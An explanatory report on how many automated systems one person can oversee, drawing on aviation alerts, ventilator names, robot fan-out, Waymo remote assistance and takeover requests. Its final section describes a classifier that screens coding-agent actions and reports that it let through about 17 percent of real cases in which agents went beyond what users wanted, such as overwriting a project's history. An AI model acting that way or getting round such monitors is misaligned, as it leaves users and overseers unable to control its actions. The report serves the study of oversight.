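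The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. It recommended that manufacturers who rely on a quick and correct response from pilots examine all the alerts that could accompany a failure. It also asked the US aviation regulator to develop standards for tools that show pilots which action to take first, and then to require such tools. The regulator's own researchers had already warned in 1996 that secondary alerts could make the main failure hard to identify. French investigators had also found that a series of failure messages had not helped the crew of Air France 447 diagnose blocked speed sensors in 2009.

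The NTSB made these recommendations while both accident investigations were still under way. It had no experiment comparing crews who got all the alerts with crews who saw only the tail movement, so it could not say how much the extra alerts contributed. MCAS's repeated commands would have been difficult to handle even without those alerts. The criticism of Boeing's test still holds, because a test without the other alerts could not show how pilots would respond to them.

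Ranking the alerts by severity might have made things worse. A stall can be fatal within seconds, so a stall warning would rank near the top, but here it was false. Hiding the warning whenever the left and right sensors disagree would also be risky, because the higher reading may be correct. The aircraft's systems would first have to identify the failed sensor, which is why the NTSB asked for tools to help with diagnosis as well as a better order of alerts.

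Diagnosis is even harder when the alerts come from systems built by different developers. If the price list that Ines's three agents share became corrupted, the invoice agent might report mismatched bills, the mail agent angry customers and the stock agent failed orders. Each alert could be correct and rightly marked urgent by its own developer's standards. A rule for combining them into one alert would need to include the fact that all three agents read the same price list, and perhaps only Ines's firm knows that.

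## Names, symbols and habits carried from one system to another

People apply what they learned on one system to the next. This usually helps, which is why someone who has driven one car can drive most others within minutes. But a driver whose old car had the indicator stalk on the left and whose new car has it on the right will probably turn on the wipers at the first few junctions. Psychologists call it *negative transfer* when habits learned on one system worsen performance on another.

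### When old habits do harm

Negative transfer is most likely when two systems look alike but work differently. Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, found this pattern in several earlier papers. For example, a driver who switches between two nearly identical cars may reach for the wrong stalk at a junction because the turn signal is on a different stalk in each car.

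The harm done by a carried-over habit depends on what the wrong action causes. Lyall and Wickens (2005), in *Mixed Fleet Flying Between Two Commercial Aircraft Types*, say the warning sign is when similar displays and circumstances call for similar but not identical actions, with very different consequences. A driver who wipes a dry windscreen by mistake in a new car does no harm. If the car's brake and accelerator were swapped, nearly everything else she had learned would still help her, but that one difference could kill her.

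Good evidence on negative transfer is scarce. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies specifically on it, most of them in laboratories. They quote a 1989 remark that personal anecdotes are very common but convincing experiments are rare. They also interviewed ten training experts, eight of them from aviation, all of whom said that their fields do not commonly measure the effects of training. Pennings and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment that found negative transfer when practice varied too much as well as when it varied too little, so adding variety is not a sure remedy.

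### Pilots who fly two types of aircraft

Airlines can save on training and schedule crews more flexibly if the same pilots fly two types of aircraft, a practice they call mixed-fleet flying. US rules limit how long these pilots may go without flying either type, typically to three months.

Lyall and Wickens tested a harsher case, in which pilots who had been flying only one of the two types had to fly the other after six months without any training on it. After comparing the aircraft, the researchers concentrated on the situations where they expected the most trouble, such as engine failures and abandoned landings. Even so, only a small proportion of their measurements showed worse performance, and there were more problems after a longer gap than a shorter one.

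They also used a more lenient statistical test than usual, and wrote that a conventional one would have hidden many of the differences. A lenient test produces more false positives, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Much of the trouble arose because pilots had to handle an engine failure during takeoff differently on the two aircraft. This led to different procedures for abandoning a landing, with or without a failed engine. Lyall and Wickens predicted, reasonably, that harmonising these procedures would remove most of the variation they saw in the pilots' manoeuvres. They also recommended harmonising the limits that pilots must remember, such as the strongest crosswind they may land in and the height at which they must disconnect the autopilot.

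The result can't be generalized to every pair of aircraft. The two types came from the same manufacturer and had much in common, which Lyall and Wickens gave as a reason the result was unsurprising. The aircraft were probably the Boeing 767-400 and 777, since Lyall and New (2005) studied that pair in *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*.

Two aircraft of the same type can also have different cockpit layouts. Soo, Mavin and Roth (2016), in *Mixed-fleet flying in commercial aviation*, observed pilots who flew one type with two layouts and concluded that each layout, together with its crew, worked as a different system.

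Switching between aircraft may also weaken a pilot's sense of what is normal. In March 2009 the first officer of an Emirates Airbus A340 in Melbourne entered a takeoff weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The laptop calculated speeds and engine power for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter, and nobody noticed the error. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway before taking off, and struck a light and several antennae.

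The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that mixed-fleet flying appears to make it harder for pilots to develop a rule of thumb for takeoff figures, because a figure that is reasonable for one variant may be wrong for another. Earlier investigations had found that crews had trouble spotting wrong takeoff figures anyway, so switching aircraft could at most have made the problem worse. This differs from negative transfer, because no old habit produced a wrong action. Ines could have the same difficulty if 40 requests a day were normal for one of her agents and a sign of trouble for another.

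Making systems more alike also has a drawback. Braune (1989), in *The Common/Same Type Rating*, warned that efforts to let pilots fly several aircraft on one licence can delay new technology, including technology that improves safety.

### Asiana flight 214

Moving between manufacturers should be harder, though the crash of Asiana flight 214 may be a less clear example than it first seems. The Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 307 people on board died. The captain at the controls was still training on the 777 and had flown it for only 33.5 hours, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. He had spent the previous five years on the Airbus A320.

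The aircraft was too high on its approach, so the captain selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft towards the altitude set on the panel. Less than a minute earlier he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude he would need if he abandoned the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle into a mode called hold, in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them.

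| Event | What the captain expected | What the 777 did |
|---|---|---|
| He selected flight level change | Less thrust and a faster descent | Added thrust and began to climb |
| He pulled the levers to idle | The autothrottle would take over again when he let go | Switched to hold and left the levers at idle |
| The speed became too low | Automatic full thrust | Nothing |

None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to hold mode. The speed fell to about 103 knots, below the 137 they had selected, before the aircraft hit the seawall.

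The last row of the table looks most like negative transfer. The A320 has a protection called alpha floor, which applies full thrust if the aircraft gets dangerously slow. In the NTSB's accident report, which Albright quotes on a website for pilots, the captain said he believed the 777's autothrottle worked in a similar way. Cox explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the autothrottle normally engages by itself when the speed falls too low, which on this approach meant about 124 knots. It does not do so in hold, and the captain didn't know about this exception.

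However, pilots with much more experience of the 777 made the same mistake. The investigators asked four of Asiana's 777 instructors about nearly the same sequence of actions, and only two knew that the autothrottle would go into hold. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's 777 pilots since 2006 said he did not learn until 2012 that hold removed the protection. In 2010 a test pilot from the US aviation regulator, who had 500 hours in the 777, was alarmed when a Boeing 787 with essentially the same logic failed to maintain its speed.

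Cox, who worked on the investigation, gives three reasons for the confusion. Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, the training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise demonstrated the protection without showing when it would fail. One ground instructor warned his students, including this captain, but he called the behaviour an anomaly, and the airline never added his warning to its manuals.

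*Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* names the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the captain's unintended switching-off of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. The five contributing factors it lists include the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The captain's years on the Airbus are not among them. The NTSB asked for 777 training to demonstrate when low-speed protection doesn't work, but none of the four recommendations to Asiana in its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) concerns differences from a pilot's earlier aircraft. Asiana and Boeing each had an obvious interest in how the automation was judged. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Asiana agreed that the system's complexity was a factor, while Boeing immediately rejected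 the idea that its automation had contributed.

The way the captain handled the controls is better evidence of an old habit. A pilot flying a 777 by hand has to trim it, which means adjusting it to hold its attitude without a constant push or pull on the control column. If a trimmed aircraft slows down, the pilot has to pull noticeably harder. The captain never trimmed after he disconnected the autopilot. He was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so a few more pounds were hard to notice. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, William Bramble, another NTSB investigator, told a conference that the captain's habit of not trimming possibly came from the A320, which he did not trim by hand.

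The captain had also flown Boeing 737s and 747s for about eleven years before the A320. If Bramble is right, some five years on the Airbus were enough to displace a much older habit, but this is only a possibility. The captain's more serious mistake was his belief about the autothrottle. Flying the Airbus may have made that belief seem natural, but the instructors' answers show that a pilot could form it without ever having flown one. To measure the effect of Airbus experience, researchers would have to compare new 777 pilots who came from Airbuses with those who came from Boeings.

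### The same sign with different meanings

Words and colours can similarly mislead operators who perform every physical action correctly. In 2005, staff at a Pennsylvania hospital nearly failed to resuscitate a patient in cardiac arrest because of a yellow wristband, which in that hospital meant "do not resuscitate". The nurse who had put it on also worked at a nearby hospital, where yellow meant that staff should not use that arm for drawing blood or placing a drip. Another clinician spotted the mistake in time, and the patient survived. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that collects reports of such events, published the case that December.

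The staff who hesitated had read the band correctly by their own hospital's rule. More training in what the colours meant would not have helped them, because the patient was already wearing the wrong band. This makes a shared colour code more attractive than it would be if the nurse's mistake could affect only the nurse's own actions.

The American Hospital Association recommended such a code in 2008: red for allergies, yellow for a risk of falling and purple for "do not resuscitate". A nurse who had learned either of the 2005 meanings of yellow would have had to unlearn it. A new standard can therefore cause negative transfer for a while, especially if hospitals adopt it at different times.

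An instrument's position on a display can carry meaning, just as a colour can. Aviation Week's *The Challenges Of Staying Qualified In Two Aircraft* describes a crew who routinely flew six jets. On five of them, the glideslope indicator, which guides the descent to the runway, was on the left instead of in its standard place on the right. Four of those five had a speed indicator on the right, so a pilot who looked there for the glideslope would have seen speed instead.

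Some names used for ventilators, the machines that help patients breathe, are almost identical. BiPAP is a brand of ventilator that usually works through a mask and raises the pressure when the patient starts to breathe in. BIPAP, with a capital I, is a mode from another manufacturer, Dräger. It switches between two pressures on a timer and lets the patient breathe freely at either. Anyone who hears the name has to work out from context which one the speaker means.

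### Different names for the same behaviour

Ventilators also have the opposite problem, with different names for modes that work on the same principle. On many ventilators, a doctor can set the volume of air for each breath, and the machine adjusts the pressure to deliver it. If the target is 450 millilitres and one breath delivers 500, the machine uses less pressure for the next. Maquet called this Pressure Regulated Volume Control, Dräger called it AutoFlow and Puritan Bennett called it Volume Control Plus, though the details differ somewhat.

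AutoFlow and Volume Control Plus also share their main risk. If a breath was too large because the patient was gasping for air, the ventilator still lowers the pressure, giving less help to someone who may need more. A nurse who learned this about AutoFlow might not carry the knowledge over to Volume Control Plus, and would then have to learn it again, possibly from a patient in difficulty.

*A Taxonomy for Mechanical Ventilation* (2014), by respiratory care researcher Robert Chatburn with El-Khatib and Mireles-Cabodevila, classifies modes without using brand names. It describes each mode by what the machine controls (volume or pressure), by the pattern of breaths that the machine and the patient start and end, and by how the machine sets its targets. Under this scheme, all three products above fall into the same class. They control pressure and adjust it from breath to breath, although two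 of the three brand names contain the words "volume control".

An international standard, ISO 19223, has defined a common vocabulary for ventilators since 2019. Some of its terms differ from Chatburn's, so clinicians may have to learn two neutral vocabularies as well as the brand names. A hospital could use either vocabulary to draw up a table of equivalent terms for its ventilators, but the screen at the bedside may still show the manufacturer's name.

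Car makers also use many names for similar functions. In 2019 the AAA, a US motoring association, counted 40 names for automatic emergency braking and 20 for adaptive cruise control. This is mostly a nuisance for a driver who changes cars, as long as she finds out what the new car can do. It is usually less dangerous than one name with two meanings, because an unfamiliar name gives her a reason to check what it does.

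### Names that overstate what a system can do

A name can also mislead someone who has only ever used one system. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, surveyed about 2,000 US drivers on five systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Teoh told them each system's name but not its maker. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Tesla's Autopilot, compared with no more than 33 percent for any of the others (Super Cruise, ProPilot Assist, Traffic Jam Assist and Driving Assistant Plus). Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3 percent for the other systems.

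Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel when using Autopilot, but Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving on certain motorways. The minority of drivers who thought they could let go of the wheel with Super Cruise were right, but only on those motorways. Whether a name overstates a system's ability therefore depends on the system as well as the name. Many of the drivers had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so their answers may partly reflect Tesla's reputation.

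In a 2020 AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study, Singer and Jenness taught 90 people about one partly automated system, using the invented name "AutonoDrive" for half of them and "DriveAssist" for the rest. People who learned about AutonoDrive were more likely to overestimate the system and more willing to do something distracting while using it. But the AutonoDrive training stressed convenience and ability, while the DriveAssist training stressed limits and the driver's responsibility. The study therefore shows that the name and description together affect what people believe, but not how much of the effect came from the name.

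Neither study tested drivers who had used such a system for months. In a 2022 survey of about 600 regular users by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 53 percent of Super Cruise users, 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of ProPilot Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. None of these systems could drive a car without supervision. Super Cruise had the highest share, although drivers in Teoh's survey had inferred less capability from its name than from Autopilot's. The most likely explanation is that months of hands-free driving influence people more than a name does, though different kinds of people may also choose different cars.

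Requiring car makers to use the same name for the same function would make it easier for drivers to switch between cars, but it wouldn't prevent exaggerated names. If all car makers had agreed on "Autopilot", drivers would have seen the same misleading name in every car.

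## How many systems one operator can oversee

An operator who moves between unlike systems loses a little time at each switch, because she has to recall what each system's colours, names and buttons mean. With three systems this hardly matters, but with 20 the delays can make her fall behind. Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many machines one person can handle, but it tends to give too high a number, mainly because it leaves out the time machines spend waiting for the operator.

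### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of robots one operator can oversee *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich's 2003 paper, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on *neglect time*, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away from it, and *interaction time*, which is how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

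If a delivery robot drives for nine minutes before it gets stuck, and the operator needs one minute to free it, she has time to free nine others while it drives. Her fan-out, the number of robots she can oversee, is therefore ten.

A developer can raise this number without making the robot more useful. A robot that drives at half speed takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time goes up while it gets less done. A more capable robot may work alone for hours but need such detailed instructions that the operator saves no time. Neglect time also depends partly on the operator, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner.

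Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do and turning that decision into commands. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. Software can choose the next robot for the operator, but if it always picks the one making the least progress, it will keep sending her back to a robot with a broken wheel. She may also need longer to understand a robot's situation if she doesn't know why the software picked it.

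If the robots differ, the operator has to adjust to a different set of abilities with each switch between them. Olsen and Goodrich call this a serious problem. They think the need to work out each robot's situation probably limits fan-out (the number of robots one operator can control at once) more than anything else, however capable the robots are. They don't quantify the effect of mixing robots.

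Researchers can also measure fan-out directly, either by adding robots until the team stops doing better or by giving the operator more robots than she can handle and counting how many are working on average. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used the formula in reverse to estimate the effort of interacting with a robot from the measured fan-out. This is useful because much of that effort is thinking, which researchers can't time directly.

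### Requests that have to wait

The formula works as if the robots took turns, each getting stuck just as the operator finishes with the last. Real requests sometimes come together. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, therefore added waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her.

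Suppose an operator oversees 20 systems, and each asks for help every 40 minutes on average. She gets a request about every two minutes. If a request takes her 1.5 minutes, she is busy 75 percent of the time. The standard formula for a queue of this kind gives the average wait:

waiting time = interaction time × *b* / (1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of her time that she is busy, so the average wait is 1.5 × 0.75 / 0.25, or 4.5 minutes. If the 20 systems come from several developers and their unfamiliar layouts add 0.4 minutes to each request, she is busy 95 percent of the time and the average wait rises to 1.9 × 0.95 / 0.05, or about 36 minutes. The wait is eight times as long, although each request takes only about a quarter longer to handle. The original fan-out drops only from about 28 to about 22, which still implies that she can handle 20 systems.

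Putting these waits into Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives a fan-out of about 8 in the first case and 2 in the second. These figures are too low, because a waiting system doesn't use the operator's time, and she eventually answers every request. Whether 20 systems are too many depends on how much harm a system does, or suffers, while it waits.

The 36-minute figure also depends on several assumptions: requests arrive at random and independently, one operator handles them one at a time, and most take less than the average time while a few take much longer. If all requests took the same time, the waits would be half as long.

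The most important assumption is that the systems keep sending requests at the same rate however many are already waiting. That may be roughly true of an agent that moves on to the next invoice while one awaits approval. But if every system stops until the operator answers, the queue is limited because a stopped system sends no more requests. The table compares the two cases. In the second, the 40 minutes start when a system resumes work.

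| | Systems carry on, 1.5 min per request | Systems carry on, 1.9 min | Systems stop, 1.5 min | Systems stop, 1.9 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator busy | 75% | 95% | 68% | 81% |
| Average wait | 4.5 min | 36 min | 2.4 min | 4.8 min |
| Requests that wait over ten minutes | 14% | 73% | 4% | 15% |

The extra 24 seconds therefore do much less harm with a fixed set of 20 systems that stop and wait, but they still double the average wait and make waits of over ten minutes about four times as common. Ines's mail agent holds a reply for ten minutes before sending it anyway, so with deadlines like that, many more messages would go out unseen.

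The 24 seconds are only an illustration, and unfamiliar layouts could add more or less time in practice. The effect of any delay depends on how busy the operator already is. If she had been busy 30 percent of the time, the same 24 seconds would have raised the average wait from about 40 seconds to just over a minute.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. With a 70 percent limit, the operator in the example could oversee 18 systems with familiar layouts or 14 with unfamiliar ones.

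### Four drones and an unnoticed problem

Cummings and Mitchell summarise earlier simulator studies, which found that one person could control 1 to 12 drones or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. The ranges are wide partly because the vehicles' level of automation varied between studies. A person can manage fewer aircraft when steering each one by hand than when only changing their plans.

For their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Groups of three people used different levels of assistance:

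- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- the timeline, with advice on how to spread out busy periods
- the timeline, with drones that armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

When a drone had to queue behind another, it waited 35 seconds on average. When the operator seemed not to realise that a drone needed attention, it waited 264 seconds. In some cases the operator had forgotten a drone that was circling over its target, and in others a drone flew into a threat area and nobody redirected it. Unnoticed problems made up 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. (These totals include the time drones waited while the operator worked on them, 82 seconds on average.)

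Adding the waits to the formula reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 to 67 percent. The reduction was smallest, at 36 percent, for the drones that armed and fired by themselves, which left the operator the least to do.

People who got advice did worst in the harder session. They kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. Following the advice sometimes resolved one conflict but created another.

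With only three people per group, the comparison between displays is weak evidence. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, so the waits in seconds don't apply to real drones. The researchers inferred that an operator who did nothing while a drone needed help hadn't noticed the problem, but an operator who had noticed and was thinking about it would have looked the same. Dekker and Hollnagel raised this difficulty about "lost awareness". Here it affects the explanation more than the result, because the drones waited whatever the operators were thinking.

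This finding affects the example of 20 systems, in which every system alerts the operator whenever it needs help. If some systems don't, as with the stock agent's oversized order, actual waits are longer than the table shows, however fast the operator works.

The four drones in that experiment were identical. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a later MIT simulator in which one operator supervises a mixed team of aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles. The mixed team is closer to an office with agents from several developers, although one research group designed the whole simulator.

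### Seventy people for 3,000 robotaxis

Driverless taxis and trucks also send requests for help to remote staff, usually when something on the road is ambiguous. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. All seven, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), replied in varying detail.

The clearest numbers come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, more than ten times the load in the drone experiment.

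Waymo's assistants respond to individual requests rather than each watching 43 cars. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and software passes the request to any free assistant with the right certification. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant can then take another request. In most cases the car resolves the situation before anyone answers. The figure of 43 cars per assistant is only a rough measure of staffing, because some of the 70 assistants belong to a specialist team that handles collisions and talks to the police, and not all 3,000 cars are necessarily on the road at once. Waymo keeps its exact ratios confidential.

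Human Progress reproduces a comment that regulators in China long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, but have since relaxed the rule. If that is right, the gap between 3 and 43 vehicles per operator probably reflects differences in the operators' jobs as well as in the cars, because an operator who has to watch vehicles can oversee far fewer than one who only answers requests.

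*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their staff step in. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate the cars' neglect time, but Waymo's other figures do limit how long its assistants could spend on each trip. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars make over 400,000 trips in that time. Even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend no more than about 1.8 minutes on the average trip. This supports Waymo's claim that the cars make nearly all the driving decisions themselves, but it doesn't show how hard or important the remaining decisions are.

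A company can't judge its staffing by response times alone, because a quick answer can be wrong. The senator's staff cite an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote assistant had given the car incorrect information. The staff give no indication that the assistant was overloaded.

### Why a shared pool helps

Pooling makes waits much shorter. If ten operators each look after their own 20 systems, each request takes 1.5 minutes, and systems keep running while they wait, the average wait is 4.5 minutes, as before. If the operators instead share all 200 systems and the next free person takes the next request, the average wait falls to about 11 seconds, although everyone is still busy 75 percent of the time. The wait falls because a free operator can take requests that would otherwise sit in a busy colleague's queue.

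This works only if any operator can help any system. If the 200 systems came from ten developers and each operator knew only one developer's product, there would again be ten separate queues, with an average wait of 4.5 minutes. Different interfaces can therefore lengthen waits by making each request take longer or by reducing the number of people who can answer it. In this example, adding 0.4 minutes to each request would raise the pool's average wait from 11 seconds to about 3 minutes, splitting the pool would raise it to 4.5 minutes, and both together would raise it to 36 minutes. Waymo avoids most of the problem because all its cars run the same company's software, though its assistants still need a certificate for each type of request.

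### The San Francisco power cut

A pool protects against requests that bunch together by chance. It gives much less protection when one event causes them all.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers at one point (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025) and put out traffic lights across a third of the city (Fortune, *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout*, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person before crossing.

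Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The confirmation requests came in a spike and formed a backlog. Some cars had to wait for answers, which worsened the congestion. Videos showed several stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing. As the blackout went on, Waymo told the fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to its depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported.

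Each request was reasonable by itself. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. But the fleet had since grown, and checks that were manageable with few cars became a burden when many cars met the same kind of junction in the same hours. Alarm floods arise in a similar way.

Averages are a poor guide when many systems need help at once. If all 20 systems from the earlier example ask at the same moment and each request takes 1.5 minutes, the last one waits 28.5 minutes, whatever the fan-out. To start on every request within five minutes, the employer would need five operators. Few employers would pay for that many, since each would be busy only 15 percent of the time on an ordinary day.

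Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests instead. It said it would give its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service, call in more staff or move requests to another centre. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. This means a long wait doesn't endanger the truck itself, but a whole fleet that stops safely can still block a city's streets.

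Two months after the power cut, Waymo told Markey that its average response time was "a matter of seconds". That can be true despite the delays during the power cut, because a few bad hours barely change an average taken over millions of miles. An employer deciding whether one person can oversee 20 systems therefore also needs to know how long requests waited on the worst day.

### One control room for several reactors

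Nuclear engineers face the same question with small reactors. NuScale, a US company, designed a plant in which one crew would run up to 12 reactors from a single control room. Unlike Ines, the crew could have the same displays and alarms for every reactor, because one company designed them all.

However, the reactors would share a site, so an earthquake or the loss of the power grid could affect all 12 within seconds. A crew that copes easily with one faulty reactor and 11 quiet ones may not cope with 12 faulty ones at once. As with the robotaxis, it makes sense to test the crew on an emergency that affects them all. Identical displays could also make it easier to act on the wrong reactor.

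### AI agents

The number of AI agents is a poor measure of an operator's workload, because agents differ in how often they ask for help. Thirty agents that each ask once a day send 30 requests, while three that each ask every ten minutes send 144 in an eight-hour day.

As agents improve, they can work alone for longer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks agents complete, measured by the time a person would need, has grown rapidly since late 2024, especially in software engineering. But an agent that has worked for longer usually leaves more for the operator to read before she can answer its request. If an agent's neglect time doubles from 40 to 80 minutes, and each request takes 3 minutes instead of 1.5, the fan-out stays at 28 and the operator of 20 agents is still busy 75 percent of the time, but the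 average wait doubles to nine minutes. She can shorten the wait by reading less carefully, which is one way approval fatigue could begin.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* treats human attention as a resource that an agent uses to reach its goal, like computing power and money. A developer can decide how freely its own agent uses that attention, but the delay from an extra request falls largely on the systems waiting behind it, which may be other developers' products. In the example with 1.5-minute requests and systems that carry on while they wait, adding one more system raises the average wait from 4.5 to 5.6 minutes. If requests took 1.9 minutes, the same addition would keep the operator busy 99.75 percent of the time, and the queue could keep growing for the whole shift.

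Alerts take up the same attention as approval requests. The five low-threshold monitors described earlier produced about 109 alerts in an eight-hour shift. At three minutes each, checking them would take 68 percent of an operator's time, not counting approval requests. Neither the monitors' developers nor the agents' developers would see the operator's total workload.

Agents may also need help at the same time more often than independent machines would, because they may depend on the same data, like the price list that Ines's three agents share. Agents that exchange messages can also pass mistakes to each other. One failure that Reid and colleagues examine is oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. They analyze what could go wrong but don't measure how many agents a person can oversee, so the comparison with drones and robotaxis remains an analogy.

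An employer can replace part of that analogy with its own logs, which can record how often each agent sends a request, how long each answer takes and how long requests wait, including on the day a shared service fails. The logs won't include requests that an agent should have sent but didn't. To find those, someone has to check a sample of the work that agents finished without asking, which takes time out of the same working day.

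## How a system hands a decision to a person

An escalation has four parts: what triggers it, what the person sees, how long they have to answer, and what the system does if they don't. A flaw in any one of these can make the escalation fail. For example, if a clear request arrives while the operator is at lunch, the outcome depends on what the system does when it gets no answer.

If the person doesn't respond, a sensible default depends on whether the system can safely wait. An AI agent that wants to delete a folder can usually do nothing until someone comes back. A car at motorway speed can't, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it will do if the driver doesn't respond.

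### When a car hands back the driving

Some cars drive themselves for a while and return control to the driver when they reach a situation they can't handle. The car first issues a *takeover request*, a warning that the driver must start driving. Designers can make the warning escalate, for instance by showing a symbol, then adding a chime, then tugging the seat belt. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car needs a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop in its lane.

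The driver's time budget is the time between the car's request to take over and the point at which the car must start braking to a stop. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a closed lane 400 metres ahead will reach it in 11 seconds. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs the last 163 metres to stop, so the driver has only 6.6 seconds. If the car shows only a small symbol for the first three seconds and then sounds a chime, a driver who was reading has 3.6 seconds left to look up, work out what is wrong and steer. At 80 km/h she would have had about 15 seconds from the request, so a car that starts to slow down as soon as it issues the request gives its driver more time.

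UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which CLEPA, an association of car-parts suppliers, describes as helping to steer and control speed while the driver remains fully responsible for watching the road and the system. The regulation came into force on 22 September 2024, according to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) in the Official Journal of the European Union. These systems never take over responsibility for driving, so their warnings are reminders to give attention that the driver should have been giving all along. One example is the hands-on request, a signal to put her hands back on the wheel.

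Regulators are now considering letting cars make fewer of these requests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April proposal to let cars withhold hands-on requests on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The site's summary *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026) describes further amendments that would strengthen monitoring of whether the driver has disengaged and require manufacturers to monitor their systems in service and report on them. GlobalAutoRegs also lists proposed changes to when the car must detect a disengaged driver, how long the driver has to confirm and how the warnings escalate.

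There is a reasonable case for not asking drivers to touch the wheel while they are watching the road. Drivers who are asked anyway learn to touch it without thinking, and rarer requests would mean more. But drivers whose hands are free need longer to take the wheel. Hands-free driving may also encourage people to expect too much of the car, as the survey of regular Super Cruise users suggested.

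The proposals therefore depend heavily on the monitoring that would replace the requests. A camera can measure where a driver is looking, but she can face the road for a kilometre without noticing the brake lights ahead. Similarly, some of the 747-400 pilots looked at a mode label without acting on it.

### What sets off an approval request

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In March 2026, it asked for approval by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The type of action triggered the request, regardless of risk, so a command that ran a harmless test produced the same kind of prompt as one that wiped a database.

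A developer who wants to escalate only risky actions has to decide which ones are risky, and reasonable people disagree about that. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules) and judge 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these imitations, but two careful developers could clearly choose different triggers.

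Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company has since moved most of these decisions from the user to software. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check. A second language model, acting as a classifier, judges most other actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

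When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The program stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If there is nobody to ask, it shuts down. Ines's mail agent, by contrast, sends the reply when nobody answers.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It also let through about nine (17 percent) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

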